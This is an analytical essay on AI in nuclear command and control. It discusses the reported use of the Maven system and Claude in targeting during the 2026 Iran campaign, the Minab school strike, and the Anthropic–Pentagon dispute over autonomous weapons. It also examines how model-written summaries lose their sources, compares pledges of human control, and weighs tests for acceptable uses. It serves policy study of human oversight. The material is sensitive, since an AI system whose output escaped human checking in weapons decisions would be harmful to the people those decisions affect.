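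Missile-defence planners use "left of launch" differently. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* explains that they mean stopping an enemy's missiles before they take off, through cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes.

The New Republic also describes a commercial system, made by Rhombus Power, that already comes close to nuclear judgements. The company, which has a $200 million Air Force contract, says it helped to calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that some activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear escalation it resembled. If so, a tool outside any nuclear command system made nuclear war less likely. One Rhombus product reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 78 per cent were accurate. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the product predicted, since a program that forecast "no nuclear attack tomorrow" every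 day would have been right every time.

### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, although planners had prepared the list beforehand. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Much of the targeting work went through the Maven Smart System, a descendant of Shanahan's project that the software company Palantir now makes. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Stanley was speaking at Palantir's own conference and may have been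 generous, but no other official has been as specific in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools turned hours or days of work into seconds and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, but he did not name the tools (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*).

Accounts of what Claude, Anthropic's language model, contributed rest mostly on unnamed sources. Klare writes that Claude was added to Maven in late 2024. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report in which two people familiar with the planning said that Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer, describes Claude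 as an extra "reasoning layer" within Maven. None of these accounts distinguishes what Claude did from what Maven's other software did. The coordinates, for example, may have come straight from a database.

Maven evidently did both data processing and decision support, which the proposed line would separate. Brennan gives a good example of the benefit of data processing. According to the head of Air Force special operations, AI cut the time needed to get threat warnings to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to a few seconds. But American officers now also have months of wartime practice with ranked target lists and courses of action, which the line would keep out of nuclear planning.

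Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the campaign could not show how such lists affect a nuclear crisis, but a war with China might. Klare says commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as missile batteries or communications nodes. Some Chinese missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and a list sorted by type could include them unless someone had marked them as nuclear. An American officer would then be approving what looked like a conventional strike, while Chinese leaders wondered whether they were losing their nuclear deterrent.

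### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. At least 157 people died, most of them children, according to the monitoring group Airwars (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its investigation's findings in late November. The public account of the cause therefore comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously.

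The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but logged them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the site several times but never corrected the entry. Planners entered the site into Maven with the other possible targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

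Officials involved in the investigation blamed a combination of old intelligence, haste, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on the AI in Maven, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times. Some personnel had expected Maven to flag stale information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, officials had told the New York Times that the strike was human error and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

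These accounts are mostly compatible. The false entry predated Maven's use in the campaign, and the software seems to have passed it along to people who wrongly assumed someone had checked it. Nothing public shows that Claude or another model misidentified the school. Agahi presents Minab as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. The failure to verify the intelligence is well established, but there is little evidence that an AI assessment was faulty.

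For nuclear decisions, the most worrying detail is that a US government analyst had noted the change years earlier, but the people choosing targets never saw the note. Banning generative AI from target selection would not have connected the system holding the note to the one used to choose targets.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and incoming missiles

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted permission to use it for "any lawful purpose". Part of the resulting dispute concerned a hypothetical missile attack. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a scenario in which hypersonic missiles were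 heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. The exchange took place in December 2025, and Amodei's answer outraged Michael, according to the article.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a similar discussion, about an intercontinental missile, took place at a meeting in January, and that the two sides gave starkly different accounts of it. In a defence official's account, relayed by Futurism, Amodei answered, "You could call us and we'd work it out." According to SecurityWeek, Michael later connected the dispute to Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system, and imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile.

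Having only ninety seconds to respond is a strong reason to automate an interceptor, but not much of a reason to automate nuclear retaliation. An interceptor fired at a false alarm wastes money and might destroy a harmless satellite, while a missile fired in retaliation could start a nuclear war. The dispute also didn't address Shanahan's concern. Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, would have allowed Claude to write summaries for an intelligence officer. The government has since barred Anthropic from military work and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it, but changing the model doesn't change what happens to a summary after it is written.

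### From staff tools to nuclear planning

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million military, civilian and contract staff access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. Earlier tools such as the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT were more experimental. GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, so staff should not enter secret material into it. But they can easily copy its output, such as a summary of foreign news reports, into a classified paper.

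The way militaries keep records makes text hard to trace to its source. Two studies of military planning by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that individual units hold much of the necessary data, often in slides and spreadsheets. Someone who copies a line from a slide often gets the claim without its source.

The Pentagon also intends to bring conventional and nuclear systems closer together. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joint command and control, which relies on AI to make sense of incoming information and includes integrating NC3 as one of its five lines of effort. The strategy is a plan, and doesn't show that Maven's output reaches nuclear staff today.

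### How a summary loses its origin

In a hypothetical crisis, an analyst asks a language model to summarise two reports about an enemy missile brigade in one sentence.

| Stage | What the text says | What has been lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | A satellite saw 40 vehicles leave the base two days ago. An intercepted message mentions an exercise. | Nothing |
| Model's summary | "The brigade has left its base and appears to be dispersing." | The exercise, the number of vehicles and the age of the image |
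| Conventional assessment | "The brigade is dispersing (moderate confidence)." | The fact that a model wrote the sentence |
| Planning slide | "Missile brigade dispersing" | The confidence level and the sources |
| Nuclear briefing | "The adversary is dispersing missiles that can carry nuclear warheads." | Any sign that this began as a guess about vehicles |

The analyst checks that the vehicles left, tidies the sentence and cites the satellite image but not the model, so later readers take "dispersing" to be the analyst's own judgement. The nuclear staff correctly add that these missiles can carry nuclear warheads, which makes the claim far more alarming, even though nobody in the chain has lied.

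A conventional assessment can also be mistaken for independent confirmation of itself. Suppose an allied intelligence service repeats the assessment, and the nuclear staff receive the ally's report as a second source. They had put the chance of attack preparations at 10 per cent, and they think a report of dispersal is four times as likely if the enemy is preparing an attack as if it is not. One report raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31 per cent. Two independent reports would raise them to 16:9, or 64 per cent. Since both reports come from the same summary, the estimate should have stayed at 31 per cent, and it should fall once somebody finds the message about the exercise.

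A useful record would begin with the model's summary and stay attached to the sentence whenever someone copies it. It would list the original reports, the observation dates, the model's version, instructions and exact output, and every later change and who made it. A nuclear briefer could then discover the exercise and see that the ally's report had the same origin as the first. If the vehicles returned to base the next day, staff could find every document that needed correcting. In Minab, the analyst's correction had no such way to reach the target list.

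An "AI-assisted" label alone would be much less useful. If most staff use GenAI.mil, most documents may soon carry the label, and a reader couldn't tell whether the model had corrected the spelling or produced the judgment that the brigade was dispersing. A full record is too long to read during an alert, but the briefing could include one line from it, such as "one satellite image, two days old, summarised by a model". Secrecy is a harder problem, because the nuclear staff may not have clearance to see the intercepted message. The record could at least show that a conflicting report exists and which office to call.

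The proposed line between data processing and generative decision support can keep a model from writing nuclear options inside the command system, but it can't keep out model-written text that an officer submits under their own name. Extending the ban to every document that might reach a nuclear planner would cover a large part of the Pentagon's intelligence work. It seems more practical to check material as it enters a nuclear briefing and mark any claim that lacks a supporting record. Staff shouldn't discard such claims outright, since a true warning might also lack one.

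### Human errors also travel unmarked

A sceptic could argue that almost all of the rest of the table would still apply if a tired analyst replaced the language model in the example. People maintained the database that contained the false entry for Minab, and KGB stations usually omitted their specific sources from field reports. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Shanahan concedes that some of the effects he describes may not differ much from those before AI.

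This is a good reason to keep the same record for sentences that people write. Intelligence Community Directive 206 already requires American intelligence agencies to cite sources in the finished analysis they distribute. The same point is a weaker reason to treat human and model errors as equally serious. A tired analyst might miss one exercise, but a model that tends to leave out exercises could do so for every analyst who uses it, in every command, and their reports would then seem to agree.

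Before the Iran campaign, Maven did in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken staff hours, according to the Los Angeles Times report. Some of those hours were presumably wasted, but they also gave colleagues a chance to ask how old a photograph was. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the AI's answer afterwards. Checking afterwards helps in a long air campaign, where commanders can learn from the first week's mistakes, but for nuclear use the answer has to be checked before anyone acts on it.

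AI could do some of that checking. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. An unnamed person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. That claim is unverified, but officers can test each flag by reading the documents it points to. A similar tool could compare a nuclear briefing with the original reports and flag the missing exercise, if someone had kept the links between them.

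## Pledges, laws and proposed tests for acceptable uses

Governments have made several public commitments about AI and nuclear weapons. These specify which actions a person must control, and they differ mainly in how early that control must begin. None of them addresses how AI-generated text could end up in a nuclear briefing.

### "Informing and executing"

The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy published in October 2022, has some of the most demanding wording. It requires a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who had suggested a pledge of this kind, told ChinaTalk that the commitment got into the review almost because Pentagon officials had more pressing concerns.

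In the US pledge, "informing" covers the steps before the President's decision and "executing" covers the steps after it. A satellite warning informs the President just as a list of options does. The United States would probably be breaking its pledge if software detected a launch and alerted the President before any officer had checked the alert, or if software sent the President an unchecked summary, ranking or new option.

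The pledge permits all of these uses as long as a person is involved at each step. A language model could draft three strike options, a planner could read them, and a general could present them, with a human in the loop throughout. The pledge therefore does not include the proposed distinction between sensing and advice.

The pledge's scope depends on the meaning of "critical". A summary of foreign news is hardly critical when an analyst writes it, but it could become so once a general repeats it to the President. On a broad reading, the pledge would cover the conventional intelligence reports used in nuclear briefings. Officials could keep it only if they knew where staff had used models, and Shanahan's disclosure rule would give them that information.

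In June 2022 Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. The next month Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi remembers the allies following the American review, although the joint paper came out three months before the review was published. He may still be right that the United States wrote the words first, because the Pentagon had sent Congress a classified version of the review that March.

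Shanahan notes that the joint paper doesn't mention AI. This is arguably an advantage, because the promise applies to any machine and nobody has to settle whether old rule-based warning software counts as AI. He adds that an early draft of a US-led declaration on military AI contained the same commitment, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

Whether a pledge permits a fully automated chain, with no human between the satellites and the leader, depends on its wording. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin writes that such a chain would technically satisfy a requirement for a human in the loop or for political control. That seems true of the British promise, since a politician still decides, but not of the American one, which also requires a human in the actions that inform the decision. However, Lin adds that nobody has made clear whether "the loop" includes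 assessing warnings or recommending targets, so an American official could argue that the chain complies.

### Narrower commitments

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi calls this much less expansive than the American pledge. He wouldn't call it an agreement, because it is one sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting. The sentence omits the American pledge's word "informing", so either country could automate its warning, analysis and recommendations without contradicting it, provided a person made the decision.

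Congress also chose narrow wording the following month, in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. As the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, US policy is that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three ways in which AI might do so:

- through the functioning of weapons systems;
- through the validation of communications from command authorities;
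- by weakening the principle that people must act to execute the President's decisions.

All three concern the weapons or the order to use them, not the information that leads to the order. The section is also a statement of policy, and its "should not" is weaker than a prohibition.

Section 1638 covers one use that the proposed line would allow, which is checking that a launch order is authentic. The proposed line would treat this as data processing because it involves recognising patterns. Participants in the Federation's workshop listed verifying identities and signals among the possible uses of AI in communications. But an error could let a false order through or block a real one, which is presumably why Congress mentioned this use.

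The Trump administration has kept the broader wording, though not prominently. At the United Nations in October 2025, a French diplomat speaking for France, Britain and the United States repeated their commitment on "informing and executing" almost word for word (France's *Explanation of vote* (2025)). The United States' own *Explanation of vote* (2025) doesn't mention AI but refers readers to that joint statement.

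| Commitment | What people must control | Could software send the leader an alert, summary, ranking or new option that nobody had checked? |
|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | The weapons, politically | Yes |
| British, French and US paper, July 2022, repeated October 2025 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions | No, if the output is critical |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions | No, if the output is critical |
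| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Mainly the execution of the President's decisions | Yes |

If a person checks each output, all five commitments permit all four uses.

### The General Assembly's resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution, which does not bind states, demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily how they will put this into practice.

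The resolution's demand is wider than the Biden–Xi sentence because it covers whole systems, including satellites and radio links, but it is looser than the American pledge. An officer who can switch off a detector is overseeing it, even if nobody reviews its alerts before they go to the President. The resolution would also allow AI-generated options, as long as people oversaw the system that produced them.

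The United Nations recorded the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

Four of the states that withheld support had already promised human control. France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. This fairly describes the preamble, which lists hallucinations, distorted decisions and shorter response times, and mentions benefits mainly for disarmament. But it is a weak reason to reject the resolution's demand, which forbids no particular use of AI.

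A broader American policy probably explains the US vote better. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the US delegation called UN efforts to control AI counterproductive and rejected any "centralized control and global governance". Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one in 2024.

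Russia argued that the resolution was premature because states have no shared definition of AI or of human control. It also wanted the subject discussed mainly among nuclear-armed states, as part of wider talks on strategic stability, according to a United Nations transcript. The point about definitions has some merit, since American experts disagree about whether their country's warning system already uses AI. However, the joint paper of 2022 avoids having to define AI by not mentioning it, though diplomats would still have to define "human control".

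Some supporters also criticized the text. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate complained that it doesn't address what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons, and might overstate the risk that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Egypt regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their original ambition without winning over the nuclear-weapon states. Japan, which abstained, wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

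The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026, and called for work on it at treaty meetings, which would include the NPT review conference planned for 2026. Through the companion resolution, it also arranged a three-day meeting of states on military AI in 2026. India set out its position that year at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that India's statement and the resolution both express the conviction that human judgement must stay at the core of nuclear decisions. India's abstention therefore doesn't show that it wants to automate them.

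### Whether people can check the output in time

Lin prefers the phrases "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" because they draw attention to what the person does. Both phrases still need to be defined in specific terms. An officer who approves an alert has little meaningful control without some information from outside the AI system, enough time to use it, and the authority to reject the alert.

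Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no official process or metric for judging proposals to use AI in NC3. They suggested asking whether people can validate an output without time pressure. This test applies to any kind of model but ranks only the extreme cases. For example, it doesn't clearly favor either launch detection during an attack, which can be validated but leaves little time, or a forecast in a peacetime war plan, which leaves plenty of time but can't be validated.

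The participants sorted actual uses roughly along the proposed line. They counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses, and planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier ones. They also became more concerned about communications and intelligence when they considered generative AI. But for early warning, they were thinking of the rule-based software that already combines data streams. In a background paper for the same workshop, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk, warned that people would probably have no time to verify an AI system's conclusions independently once missiles were in flight. The lower-stakes rating is therefore hard to apply to a learned detector used during an attack.

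A more useful version of the test is whether somebody can check the output before the deadline. In an invented example, the conferences, the President's choice and the transmission of an order take ten minutes in total. An intercontinental missile arrives after 30 minutes and radar confirms it after ten, which leaves ten minutes to spare. A missile from a nearby submarine arrives after 12 minutes and radar confirms it after four, so the President would have to act before the confirmation or cut two minutes from the other steps. The same detector can therefore pass the test for one missile and fail it for another, although the proposed line would allow both uses.

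### How bad a failure would be

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy fellow's paper for the Federation of American Scientists, calls for stricter oversight wherever a failure could directly affect escalation or the credibility of deterrence. A model of how warheads age carries less operational risk, although a badly secured one could leak weapons data. Early warning and decision support both carry much higher stakes, so this approach groups sensing with advice, whereas the proposed line separates them.

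Under the fellow's plan, several Pentagon offices, Strategic Command and the agency that maintains US warheads would write the framework together. Testers would measure how often a model makes up information when given data like those it would process in service. They would also simulate attacks on the system and watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure.

Testing the operators matters because a better model can make the whole system more dangerous. To take invented figures, suppose that four false alerts a year reach a leader, and the chance of a mistaken launch after each is one in 10,000. The annual risk is about 0.04 per cent. A new detector cuts the false alerts to one a year, but everyone now trusts it, so the chance of a mistaken launch after a false alert rises to one in 1,000. The annual risk is then 0.1 per cent, two and a half times as high. Trust might rise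 much less than this, but a test of the detector alone couldn't show how much.

The severity of a system's possible failures is a good guide to how much testing it needs. It is a poor guide to whether the system should be used. Failures in missile warning, for example, are severe with or without AI, so the useful comparison is with the software already in place. Another problem is that Strategic Command, which wants the decision-support tools, would help apply the framework, along with the Pentagon's AI office.

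### Lin's five principles

Lin's principles concern the setting in which a state uses AI as well as the AI itself:

1. People remain the most important element in nuclear command and control.
2. The risks of AI depend on a state's whole nuclear posture, including its forces and doctrine.
3. States are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements that limit AI in order to protect their forces from a first strike.
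4. Each state can reduce the risks from its own AI by limiting itself.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control.

Lin's six conditions for lower-risk uses belong to the fourth principle. He thinks a use is more likely to make sense the more of these conditions it meets.

The second principle explains why no list of acceptable uses would suit every country. A false alert could start a nuclear war if a state plans to launch on warning, while the same alert from the same detector would cause a terrible but temporary scare if the state plans to wait for detonations. This difference comes from the state's launch plans, not from whether the model detects or generates.

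Lin illustrates the fifth principle with examples from security. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs that they have become unreliable, such as financial trouble or drug misuse. AI could search the large volume of records and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help control entry to a site by recognising people by the way they walk. Both uses are data processing, so they would be allowed under the proposed line. Staff would normally have time to correct a mistaken flag.

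### Three uses compared

The table applies these tests to three uses. The answers are judgements about typical cases, and a particular system could do better or worse.

| Question | Launch detection under attack | Option drafting in peacetime | Option drafting under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the proposed line allow it? | Yes | No | No |
| Can people check the output? | Yes, with a second sensor | Facts and arithmetic, but not the adversary's reaction | The same parts as in peacetime |
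| How much time do they have? | Minutes | Weeks or months | Minutes |
| Could a failure lead to escalation? | Yes, directly | Yes, if nobody notices it before a crisis | Yes, directly |
| Can the system work without the AI? | Yes, if the older software keeps running | Yes | Yes, with the prepared options |
| Can people limit the damage? | Yes, if a second sensor has to confirm | Yes, by withdrawing the option | Not once missiles have left |

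Drafting options during an attack does worst on the tests, and here they mostly agree with the proposed line. Because options are already prepared, a president could manage without the AI, which is also a good reason not to take the risk. The tests might allow one small exception. If an attack destroyed some American missiles, software could reassign the surviving ones to targets whose value people had already set, and a second program could check the arithmetic in seconds. The proposed line, read literally, would forbid AI from doing even that.

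The line between sensing and generative decision support would permit AI launch detection even during an attack, while the proposed tests would permit it only if an independent sensor has to confirm the detector's alerts and the older software keeps running beside it. An enemy planning a large attack might well try to destroy the radars first. The detector would then lose its independent check, and officers should give its alerts less weight, even though the software had not changed.

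The tests give different results for option drafting in peacetime. It looks fairly safe on the workshop's test, because planners have months to review a draft. A framework based on severity would treat it more strictly, because an error can stay in a plan for years if nobody uses that time to check it, much as the outdated entry for the school in Minab stayed in a target database. The result is mixed on Lin's conditions, since he counts time for review in favour of choosing targets in advance but considers AI poorly suited to recommending courses of action.

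A sensible rule would therefore let a model draft, in peacetime, parts of an option that planners can verify, and would require planners to verify them before the option enters a plan. It would treat any forecast of the adversary's reaction as an assumption for people to debate. The proposed line forbids all of this drafting.

The line does have the practical advantage that "no generated options" is a short instruction a young officer can follow on a night shift. The tests require someone to judge each system and each situation, and officials who want a new tool will tend to judge it favourably. An organisation could get some of the benefits of both approaches by applying the tests in advance and giving the officers on duty a short list of approved uses.

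### Why another state could hardly check

In nuclear arms control, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction and observe missile tests. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* explains that AI is harder to verify because developers work indoors, mostly on civilian products, and an inspector can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code actually running on it. Lin thinks a determined state could disguise the purpose of that code fairly easily.

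A state would be very reluctant to let foreign inspectors into a command post, because they might learn how to disable it. If it did let them in, they could copy the software and test it, but the staff could install something else after they left. Even permanent monitoring of the software would not be enough to enforce the proposed line, because the same language model can summarise a report or draft a strike option, and the difference might be one sentence that an officer types.

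A human in the loop is no easier to verify. Inspectors could watch an exercise in which an officer spends two minutes examining each alert before passing it on, but they would learn little about whether the officer would take that long in a war, or whether a commander would order the staff to skip the step.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to get a launch order to its missiles even if an attack had killed the leadership. In most public accounts, a few officers in a bunker have to take the final step, but outsiders have argued for decades about how automatic the system is. Russia is the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states without a public pledge of human control, although the Federation of American Scientists reports signs that its officials hold similar views. Participants in the Federation's workshop worried that states would assume a rival had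 connected its warning system directly to its missiles.

Verification matters much more for some limits than for others. If two states promised not to use AI to track each other's submarines, each would gain from secretly breaking the promise, so neither could safely rely on it. By contrast, a ban on unchecked AI alerts mainly protects the state that adopts it from its own mistakes. American officials have a reason to keep such a ban even if Russia doesn't, so they don't need to verify Russian compliance.

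States could still give one another some evidence of compliance. An American president could publish a rule that two officers must confirm every AI alert against a separate sensor, and Congress could question commanders about it under oath. Foreign analysts could then compare the commanders' answers with budget documents and calls for proposals. None of this would prove that officers follow the rule, and China and Russia publish far less material to compare.
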